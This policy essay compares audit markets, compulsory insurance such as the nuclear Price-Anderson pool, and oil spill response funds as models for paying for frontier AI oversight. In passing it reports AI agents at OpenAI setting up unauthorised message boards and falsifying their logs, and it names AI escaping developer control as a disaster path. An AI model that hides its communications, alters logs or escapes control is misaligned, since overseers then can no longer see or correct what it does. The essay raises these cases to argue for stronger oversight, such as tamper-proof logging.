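*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, contains the best-known argument for buying oversight from private firms. In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

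Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Private regulators could pay for that expertise out of their fees, and they would win customers by finding cheaper, faster or more reliable methods, such as a way to check a model in a week instead of three months.

Illinois has adopted a requirement that developers buy audits, but it does not license the auditors. California will designate auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Neither state has set an outcome that would show whether an auditor's clients had become safer. Without such an outcome, the government may judge a fast audit that finds nothing to be as good as one that finds every problem, and a developer could well prefer the audit that finds nothing.

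A good reputation can keep an auditor honest, but less so when the auditor has few clients. Suppose an auditor has n clients that pay the same fee. If it reports a serious failure, it loses that client. If it hides the failure, it keeps the client but has a probability d of being found out and losing all n. Honesty is more profitable only if d × n is greater than 1. The chance of exposure must therefore be above 1% for an auditor with 100 clients, but above 33% for an auditor whose only clients are three AI developers.

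Having many clients may not make an audit firm independent, because the person who signs the report may depend on one client even if the firm does not. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001.

### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

Ball, who prefers private verification to a state licensing body, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would receive protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. Developers would pay for certification to get this protection.

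An example with invented numbers shows the danger. A developer faces a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion lawsuit over misuse, an expected cost of $20 million. A strict certifier charges $8 million, including the cost of the repairs it demands, and halves the risk. A lenient one charges $3 million and changes nothing. The developer's expected yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Choice | Without legal protection | With legal protection |
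|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 20 | 20 |
| Lenient certifier | 3 + 20 = 23 | 3 |
| Strict certifier | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 |

Without the protection, the developer hires the strict certifier because safer models save it money. With the protection, it hires the lenient one, and the victims of misuse bear the whole $20 million.

Ball's proposal would not protect reckless or deceitful conduct, and it would let the government revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored its clients' failures. These safeguards would work if officials could recognise a lenient certifier before a disaster, which is difficult when disasters are rare.

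According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version of the bill could have given certified developers some protection of this kind. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. This is the better rule, because a court can give a careful audit more weight than a superficial one.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether an auditor's independence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which four economists ran with the state's pollution regulator.

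Gujarat's formal safeguards were stronger than those Illinois will have. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

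The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
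- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The readings for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, were especially revealing. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention:

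| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

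Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams a litre at plants whose waste gets no further treatment. The average at those plants was 191 milligrams a litre, and the legal limit was 30.

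Most of the improvement came from less water pollution at the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also increase the estimate, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine, including the plants' past violations.

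The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect. In theory, the changes also support each other. A randomly assigned auditor does not lose a client by being honest, so even a small chance that someone will repeat the readings can make honesty worthwhile. But if nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe the assigned auditor.

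Gujarat later made part of the system permanent. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports that the regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules require auditors' work to be double-checked.

### What carries over to AI

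The trial is a strong warning about the Illinois act. A ban on fees that depend on the result prevents an explicit deal to pay for a favorable audit, but an auditor can still expect a satisfied client to hire it again next year. Illinois does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer, and the act does not provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

Random assignment would be harder to use for AI than it was in Gujarat, because AI auditors are less interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to take the same measurements. AI has a handful of evaluators, some of which specialise in biology or cyberattacks, so random assignment could send a developer the wrong experts. It would make more sense for the state to choose a suitable auditor for each developer and replace that auditor every two or three years.

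Checking the auditors is harder for frontier AI. A college could measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a developer's protections against misuse are adequate, so two competent experts might honestly disagree. Paying auditors according to how closely they agreed with a second expert could then encourage them to guess the usual opinion and leave out unusual concerns.

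A second team could check some parts of an AI audit by rerunning a test on the same version of a model, or by looking in the developer's logs for evidence that a safety test took place on the date in the report. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical design in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. With a developer's help, a state could hide a few false records among the documents and count how many the auditor found.

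Random checks are less useful for AI than for factories because there are so few developers to audit. If six developers each have one audit a year and each audit has a 20% chance of being checked, there is a 26% chance that none is checked in a given year. But with only six audits, the state could afford to recheck part of every one.

Illinois could also pay the auditors from a central fund without much new administration, because it already collects a fee from the same developers. If an audit cost $2 million, six would add $12 million a year to the total, and rechecking a fifth of the work would add about another $2.4 million. This would resemble the pooled AI Assessment Fund, except that developers could not refuse to contribute.

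Honest reports are of little use if nobody acts on them. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator cut off the water or electricity of nearly 10% of the plants. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no audit in a typical year, and the new system did not significantly change that. An Illinois developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of at most $1 million the first time. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The act does not let the state stop a release because of a bad audit. Bad publicity and lawsuits may influence developers more than the fine does, but both depend on what the redacted report reveals.

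### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit may also come too late, since a developer can train and release several models between reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, though no law obliges either company to keep its promise.

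An embedded evaluator could watch a model's training and see warnings before anyone edits them. One at OpenAI might have found the agents' unauthorised message boards weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

But someone who spends every day with a company's staff may start to see problems the way they do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited each plant for only about three days a year, so the trial did not test what happens when an inspector works on site every day.

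Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill on embedded evaluators, under which developers might pay the evaluators. The evaluators would then need protection from the companies they evaluate. One precedent is American slaughterhouses, where federal inspectors work inside the plants. The government pays for their normal hours and the plant pays the government for their overtime, but the plant cannot dismiss an inspector who stops the production line. A bill could likewise let a public body appoint the AI evaluators and collect the cost from developers.

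A federal law might also replace the Illinois audits, because the Illinois act lets a developer comply with a designated federal law instead if that law requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. An embedded evaluator whom the developer could remove would be a poor substitute for even the limited audit that Illinois requires.

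## Compulsory insurance: the nuclear liability pool and proposals for AI

If the law required AI developers to insure themselves against harm to other people, insurers would have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards and charge careless ones more. An insurer that missed a danger would have to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor might only lose a client. The United States has required nuclear power plants to carry insurance since 1957.

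### Soares's bill for risk

Nate Soares argues that even libertarians, who might be expected to oppose compulsory insurance, should want developers to pay for the risks they impose. He starts with a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust. A common libertarian answer is to make the neighbour pay for the harm. He can't do so if the harm is greater than everything he owns, so he should carry insurance. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of causing damage ten times greater than they can pay for, they can pool their money in advance to cover the unlucky ones. Soares thinks someone who keeps the winnings from a gamble and leaves the losses to strangers is in effect stealing from them.

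Ordinary insurance does not work when the possible loss is everyone's death. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants "apocalypse insurance" to pay people before the event. Developers would compensate everyone exposed to the risk, much as airlines could pay homeowners a tiny sum for the chance of a crash. Nozick considered compensation of this kind as one option. Soares does not expect any such scheme to be adopted, and in practice he supports a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by states.

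A man who stacks dynamite against his neighbour's wall has surely done something wrong before it explodes. This makes it hard to accept the reply a follower of Rothbard would give, that developers owe nothing yet because a vague future danger is not aggression.

Setting the price is a more serious problem. Suppose the world is worth $2,000 trillion, or roughly 20 years of its output. A developer with a 0.4% chance of destroying it would owe $8 trillion, and one with a 10% chance would owe $200 trillion. No one can tell from accident records which figure is right, and officials with the power to choose one could use the same power against other activities they disliked. Some people would also refuse any sum, so the scheme has the same problem with refusals as an assurance contract.

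Soares makes a good case that developers should pay something, but gives no method for calculating the amount. A practical scheme would have to start with disasters small enough to price and that leave survivors to compensate.

### What a premium changes

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in assets wants to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to outsiders. Extra safeguards would cost $100 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. In these invented figures, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

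| | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to outsiders | 200 | 50 |
| Developer's costs if uninsured | 60 | 100 + 15 = 115 |
| Developer's costs if its premium equals expected damage | 200 | 100 + 50 = 150 |

The uninsured developer can lose only its $3 billion, so it saves money by skipping the safeguards. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof", because no court can make it pay more than it has. The premium makes the safeguards worth buying. It can also prevent a release. If the model would earn $120 million, the uninsured developer would release it without safeguards, but the insured one would lose money with or without them and so would not release it.

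A developer that can lose only $3 billion has no selfish reason to buy $10 billion of cover, so the law has to require it. The premium must also fall when the developer takes more care. If the insurer charged $200 million regardless of care, the developer would have no financial reason to buy the safeguards, since the insurer would pay for any disaster. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

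Insurers can also run out of money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but says it did not fund his research.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a fair premium for a $20 billion policy is only $20 million. If the developer could halve the risk for $100 million, it would spare outsiders $500 million in expected damage but save only $10 million on its premium, so insurance alone would not give it enough reason to spend the money.

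### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The Price-Anderson Act, which became law in 1957, covers the public's claims for injury, property damage and evacuation costs after a nuclear accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy | The damaged site's insurer | $500 million |
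| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | Not specified |

Each site buys its first $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that is the only seller. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

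The owners do not pay for the second layer until an accident happens. If claims exceed $500 million, they split the excess equally across all reactors of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This charge, called a retrospective premium, cannot exceed about $158 million per reactor. For example, an accident that caused $3.35 billion of damage would use up the first policy and leave $2.85 billion to share. The owners would owe $30 million for each reactor, including those on the other side of the country.

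The owners can pay in yearly instalments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) gave the limit at the time as $19 million per reactor a year. This limit protected owners from a sudden bill but could also have delayed payments to victims.

The surcharge of up to $7.9 million per reactor brings the total to just over $16 billion, where the owners' liability ends. *Senate Report 109-99* describes this cap as what owners receive in exchange for carrying the compulsory cover. If damages exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress for further compensation, and the act does not identify a source for the money.

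The system's one notable test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families during the accident and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. No accident had reached the second layer by 2018, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work.

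The second layer gives each owner some reason to worry about everyone else's reactors. But it charges a well-run reactor as much as a badly run one, so it does little to reward careful owners.

### A mutual insurer with inspectors

Nuclear operators rely on a different insurer for damage to their own plants. Since the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site, so that the owner can afford to stabilise and decontaminate it. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, sells this cover.

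NEIL insures a plant only if its operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry also set up after the accident. INPO inspects plants, does research and gives operators report cards and recommendations. According to Trout, NEIL considers these inspections when it decides whom to insure and what to charge. A bad inspection can therefore cost an operator money before anything goes wrong.

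The members might also have reason to pay for each other's safety. In an invented example, fifty plants share their losses equally, and $2 million of repairs at the weakest plant would cut expected claims by $5 million a year. That plant would save only $100,000 a year, so it would not pay for the repairs alone. The mutual could pay for them and leave its members $3 million better off in the first year. Alternatively, it could raise the weak plant's premium by $5 million until the plant made the repairs.

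Operators also put pressure on each other directly. After Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pushed for a quick settlement. Trout also describes how INPO got two senior executives at one company dismissed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The leak worked because the commission could take away the company's licence.

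The history suggests that sharing the bill after an accident is not enough. Congress created the retrospective premiums in 1975, but operators formed INPO and NEIL only after they saw at Three Mile Island how much one plant could damage the whole industry. Trout concludes that paying premiums in advance, to an insurer the operators own, works better. That may be right, but public anger and tougher regulation came at the same time. Unlike the Gujarat audit trial, this history has no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from insurance.

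### Compulsory membership as research funding

Trout's paper, published in December 2025, asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. There must first be some weakness in the firms' incentives for the insurer to correct. The insurer must then do enough to prevent losses to outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. Trout finds that this is most likely under the following conditions:

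- The insurance covers rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers already punish companies for many ordinary product faults.
- A few large companies hold big policies, which makes it worthwhile to inspect each one closely.
- One specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, covers them all. Competing insurers have less reason to pay for research, because rivals benefit from it too.
- The law is stable and makes it clear who must pay. When liability depends on proving negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to help its client avoid blame than to prevent the harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden.

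Trout proposes that only the leading developers should have to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more and could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or biological weapons. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would share its parent's incentives to take risks. He thinks a broader requirement with coverage limits of around $100 million would achieve little, since insurers could wait and see what went wrong.

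Developers have little reason to pay for some kinds of safety research, because the costs come first and competitors can copy the results. A mutual insurer would collect premiums from all of them and could spend part of the money on research that reduced everyone's claims. Trout argues that a government that required developers to join would in effect make them fund safety research together.

A mutual could also spend more on testing than a club, because it would have to pay for harm to outsiders. In the five-developer example, a club that considers only its members stops at a testing budget of $20 million. If testing benefits outsiders only by preventing damage, and the mutual must pay for all such damage, its members would save money by raising the budget to the efficient $100 million. If a liability cap and gaps in the cover left the mutual paying for only a quarter of the damage, they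 would stop at $40 million.

This is an advantage over a levy, because the legislature would not have to estimate the right research budget. It would still have to decide what developers are liable for, and the insurer would fund only research that might reduce claims. Trout expects an insurer to support work on detecting dangerous abilities or controlling untrustworthy AI agents, but not speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' products.

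### How well frontier AI fits

Frontier AI easily meets the condition of having a few large policyholders, but in a small group each member must cover a larger share of a huge loss. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion second layer, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would each have to promise $2.5 billion, almost 16 times the maximum retrospective premium for a reactor.

Trout judges that four of the six companies, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, could each pay a $20 billion claim without insurance. He is less sure about OpenAI. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but it does not hold that amount in cash, and they might refuse to put in more money after a disaster. He thinks being unable to pay $20 billion is mainly a problem for start-ups.

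The best argument for insuring the largest AI companies is therefore that they may neglect rare dangers, even though they could pay for the damage. Trout thinks competition for customers, the copying of research and founders' overconfidence matter more than a shortage of assets. An insurer that covers all the competitors has no stake in which one wins, so it has less reason to let any of them neglect safety.

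The lack of loss data is a much bigger obstacle. If five developers operate for three years without a disaster, the insurer has 15 developer-years of experience. Even if each developer had an 18% chance of disaster every year, there would be about a 5% chance of such a clean record, so the insurer cannot use it to tell a very dangerous industry from a fairly safe one. Investigating smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can help an insurer understand how a larger one might happen, but not how often to expect one.

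Insurers have managed without good data before. Trout finds that they price known dangers, including nuclear accidents, reasonably well, but have done badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. He suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

Several developers could also suffer losses at once. Suppose five members of a mutual each have $2 billion of cover and a 1% yearly chance of needing all of it. A fair premium is $20 million each, or $100 million in total. If the risks are independent, two or more members will claim in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. But if all five models share a flaw that attackers can exploit, the mutual could owe $10 billion at once, equal to 100 years of premiums. Nuclear plants can share design faults too, but a meltdown at one does not usually cause meltdowns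 at others. An AI mutual would need large reserves or a government guarantee.

Ordinary insurers were unwilling to offer enough cover in late 2025. Some sold policies for smaller failures of AI products, but others were beginning to exclude AI from their general policies. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might cover catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expected the market to fail at limits much above $500 million, well below the $2 billion he recommends.

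A law that simply required developers to buy such a policy could therefore shut them down. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers did not. Early nuclear insurers offered cover only after the government intervened. With an annual premium of 8% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year, which the largest developers could afford but a small competitor might not.

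### The case against

A cap on liability can be a hidden subsidy. Suppose a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. About $84 billion of that would be above the Price-Anderson limit, so the public, rather than the owners, bears an expected cost of around $840,000 a year. That is not far below the average premium for a site with one reactor. The government helps smaller reactors more directly by promising to cover up to $500 million of their liability, according to the American Nuclear Society.

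The calculation overstates what owners gain from the cap. An owner with $10 billion in assets could not pay a $100 billion claim even without the cap, and the nuclear pool offers victims more than that owner could pay alone. Capping such an owner's liability in exchange for guaranteed cover can therefore leave the public better off.

Capping liability would be a bad bargain with a rich AI developer. Suppose a developer owns $300 billion and has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Without a cap, it could lose everything it owns, so its expected loss is $300 million. A $16 billion cap would cut that to $16 million and remove most of its financial reason to be careful. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm, because extra liability eventually stops making companies more careful. But no one has shown where that point lies for AI, so a law should require insurance up to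 a fixed amount and leave the developer liable for any damage above it.

Trout expects the worst moral hazard from compensation funds that charge everyone the same rate, such as the American oil-spill fund. A mutual for AI could also charge flat rates if its members could not agree on whose model was more dangerous. Its largest members might also vote for terms that a new competitor could not meet, and the competitor could not legally operate without a policy. A public regulator would need to review premiums and membership conditions.

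Many harms would remain outside the system. Insurers find it harder to reduce losses from deliberate misuse, and a court may be unable to tell which developer is responsible when several companies' AI agents cause damage together. Insurance against human extinction would affect a developer's incentives only through its price, and a selfish insurer would have no reason to demand safeguards, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

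Trout hopes that precautions against insurable disasters will also make extinction less likely. They may, when an insurable disaster and extinction could start in the same way, for example with an AI system escaping its developer's control. He has also suggested that governments charge premiums for disasters too large for private insurers and spend the money on safety. That would be a tax on risk, and to set it, officials would have to choose between risk estimates as far apart as 0.4% and 10%.

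## An industry-paid response force: oil spills after 1990

Insurance can pay for damage, but a hospital whose computers are under attack also needs engineers who can start work that night. Somebody has to pay those engineers between attacks. The American oil industry has faced the same problem since March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. That June, according to MarineLink's *Marine Spill Response Corporation*, an industry task force reported that neither oil companies nor the government could handle a tanker spill of that size.

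Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes the industry pay to prepare for spills as well as to clean them up.

### Paying crews to wait

The act requires operators of tankers and many oil facilities to file a response plan. The plan must show that the operator has arranged for enough people and equipment to deal with its worst-case spill. An operator that needs a plan may not handle or transport oil without one.

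Few shipowners could afford their own fleet of skimmers, which lift oil off the water, and booms, the floating barriers that contain it. Many instead pay an organization that keeps this equipment ready for all its customers. One is the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC), a non-profit that grew out of a project by 20 oil companies. They founded it in August 1990, the month the act became law. They had begun planning earlier, so the law does not fully explain MSRC's founding, although they knew Congress was likely to act.

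In April 1991, MSRC's president, Costello, described its early plans in *Best Effort Response To Cleaning Up Oil Spills*. They called for a five-year, $800 million programme with five regional response centres. That averages $160 million a year, more than 50 times the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue.

MSRC's money comes through a separate non-profit, the Marine Preservation Association. A company must join the association before it can name MSRC in its response plans, according to MSRC's *Become a Customer*. When MSRC was founded, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Petroleum Industry Forms Oil Spill Response Organization* reported that the association would finance MSRC but not direct it, and that nobody on MSRC's board would have ties to the oil industry. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's members appoint its directors.

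Members' dues cover the whole cost of staying ready, so MSRC does not depend on spills for its basic income. A company that earned money only from spills would have a reason to prolong a cleanup, and might have to lay off its crews after a year with few spills.

Fees at its Canadian counterpart on the Pacific coast, WCMRC, also pay only for readiness, and the polluter pays for any actual response. WCMRC's *Rates & Fees* lists an annual charge of 1,000 Canadian dollars for each vessel or facility, plus $2.264 per tonne of bulk oil since January 2025. A tanker carrying 80,000 tonnes would therefore owe about $181,000 for that cargo. A cooperative in Washington State instead charges ships for each visit. According to MSRC's *Maritime Shipping*, a ship pays between $1,100 and $7,500 the first time it enters, depending on how much it could spill, and $275 for each later entry.

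A developer can leave a voluntary AI testing fund and keep selling its models. The law prevents the same problem in oil shipping because a tanker owner cannot carry oil without a response plan, which makes membership in the response force worth far more than the dues. However, operators have little reason to buy more readiness than the rules require.

### A tax on every barrel

Some spills come from an owner who cannot pay, refuses to pay or never comes forward. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund covers these cases, and also pays for urgent work while the government bills the owner. Its main source of income has been a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) traces the tax through several lapses:

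| Period | Tax per barrel |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 5 cents |
| 1995 to early 2006 | None |
| April 2006 to 2008 | 5 cents |
| 2009 to 2016 | 8 cents |
| 2017 and 2018 | 9 cents |
| 2019 | None |
| 2020 to 2025 | 9 cents |

The tax expired again on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). Congress does not appear to have renewed it. The tax was 9 cents a barrel, or about 0.13% of the price of oil at $70 a barrel.

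The fund held more than $1 billion in the mid-1990s, fell to $485 million in fiscal 2006 and reached $9.6 billion by the end of fiscal 2024. Letting the tax expire is defensible for now, although an opinion article in Common Dreams argued that it exposed the country to unnecessary risk. The fund earned $362 million in interest in fiscal 2024, more than it had been spending in recent years, and its balance would cover six spills at the limit of $1.5 billion per spill. That limit is a bigger weakness than the expired tax, because it leaves the rest of a catastrophe unfunded however much money the fund holds.

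The Coast Guard, which runs the fund, can draw $50 million a year for emergencies without waiting for Congress and can advance more from the main account. OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery* records extra emergency funding of $75 million and then $45 million in fiscal 2026. Some of the emergency money went to the continuing cleanup after an August 2025 explosion at Smitty Supply, according to OpenOMB.

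The fund is supposed to recover what it spends from whoever caused the spill. SAFETY4SEA's *Improved controls needed for oil spill removal disbursements* reports figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. Excluding Deepwater Horizon, the fund paid out over $360 million in fiscal years 2011 to 2013, billed $272 million and collected $39 million. Collections in those years were about 11% of spending, though some payments may have arrived later. One reason for the shortfall is that the law limits how much many spillers owe.

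### Who paid for Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The well, owned mainly by BP, leaked for nearly three months and released well over 100 million gallons of oil.

The emergency account ran short, even with a $100 million advance. In June Congress let the Coast Guard take repeated advances of up to $100 million each. GAO's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011) and later settlements show where the money came from:

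| Payment | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's spending on the spill | Over $626 million | By May 2011 |
| BP's payments towards federal and state cleanup costs | Over $700 million | By May 2011 |
| Claims paid to individuals and businesses through a facility BP financed | $4.2 billion | By May 2011 |
| BP's settlement with governments | Over $20 billion | October 2015 |
| All payments by BP and other responsible companies | About $67 billion in 2018 dollars | Total |

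BP paid quickly, and by 12 October 2010 it had paid $518.4 million of the $581 million billed for government work, according to GAO. The fund's balance grew, partly because the Coast Guard also billed the companies $315 million for its own staff and equipment. The 2015 settlement, described in Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Settlement Finalized, Rises to More Than $20B* (2015), included $250 million for response costs. The Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council oversees $8.8 billion of restoration money, which BP is paying over 15 years.

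Less than 1% of the total passed through the fund, so Deepwater Horizon mostly tested BP's wealth and willingness to pay. The law capped BP's liability for damages, excluding cleanup costs, at $75 million unless there was gross negligence or a safety violation, but BP agreed to pay far more. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* examined what would have happened if BP had refused, and concluded that the existing limits could not cover such a disaster. If a company with $2 billion caused $10 billion of damage today, it could pay at most $2 billion and the fund another $1.5 billion, leaving victims with $6.5 billion in uncompensated losses.

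GAO found another flaw in the fund's limit, which was $1 billion per spill at the time. The limit counted money that BP had already repaid, so after spending $1 billion on the spill, the fund could not have spent more even if BP had returned all of it. GAO suggested counting only the unrecovered amount. Congress later raised the limit to $1.5 billion.

The funding worked better than the cleanup. A presidential commission concluded in January 2011 that spill response technology and practice had fallen behind the risks of deepwater drilling. The government estimated that skimmers had collected only about 3% of the oil. A year before the explosion, the Congressional Research Service (2009) had warned that experienced responders were being lost and that funding might be inadequate. Because the industry had a good record on spills, fewer people had practice in handling a large one.

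### An AI version

No published AI proposal appears to use the oil spill system as its model, though several contain parts of it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that developers and other institutions tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs. *Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*, a 2024 opinion article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, calls on AI companies to set up an emergency fund, which could pay for rapid response. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making rival developers jointly cover catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, as in American deposit insurance. Shared liability would give developers a reason to watch each other, but would not by itself put engineers on call.

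An AI law could combine the four parts of the oil system. The version below is only an illustration:

| Part | Oil spills | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory duty | Operators must plan for a worst-case spill | Developers must keep reliable records and have a response team under contract |
| Choice of supplier | Operators choose a response organization | Developers choose who contains an incident and repairs the damage |
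| Common fund | A barrel tax covers gaps and urgent work | A levy pays for investigators, their computing power and urgent help for victims |
| Recovery | The government bills the spiller | The government bills the responsible developer |

AI developers should not choose who investigates their incidents. A shipowner can safely choose who cleans up an oil spill because anyone can see whether the beach is clean, but a lenient investigator is as hard to spot as a lenient auditor. A public body should therefore assign the investigators, and the fund would pay their salaries whether or not there was an incident.

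Suppose the fund employs 24 investigators at $400,000 each, or $9.6 million a year. Another $2.4 million would cover the AI reading for six inquiries like the one into the Hugging Face attack. Split equally among five developers, the $12 million total is $2.4 million each. The investigators could use some of this money to run downloadable models on their own machines, so they would not need credits from the company under investigation.

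Investigators also need unaltered records. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on an internet forum, would have responders spend the first six hours preserving evidence before settling on an explanation. That may be too late if AI agents have already falsified their logs, as some did at OpenAI. A law could require developers to copy logs continuously to storage that their models cannot change.

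Victims of an oil spill usually take their claims to the responsible company first. If it refuses, or does not settle within 90 days, they can apply to the fund. A hospital locked out of its computers could not wait that long, so an AI fund might send engineers at once and bill the developer. BP's claims facility made 169,142 emergency payments, averaging about $15,000. It later offered individuals $5,000 and businesses $25,000 if they gave up all further claims against BP. An AI fund should not attach that condition to urgent help, because the victim of a breach may not discover for months what the attackers took.

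The cost to other developers depends heavily on how much the fund recovers. If the fund spent $30 million a year on incidents and recovered 90%, it would lose $3 million. If it recovered only 11%, as the oil fund did in 2011 to 2013, it would lose almost $27 million. Compulsory insurance would help, since the fund could then bill an insurer.

Compensation schemes pay victims faster and more cheaply than courts do, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), but they create moral hazard. Recovering the money from the developer at fault reduces this risk. The oil law also removes the liability cap for a spiller that fails to report the spill or cooperate with responders. A similar rule could make hiding an AI incident far more expensive than New York's fines do.

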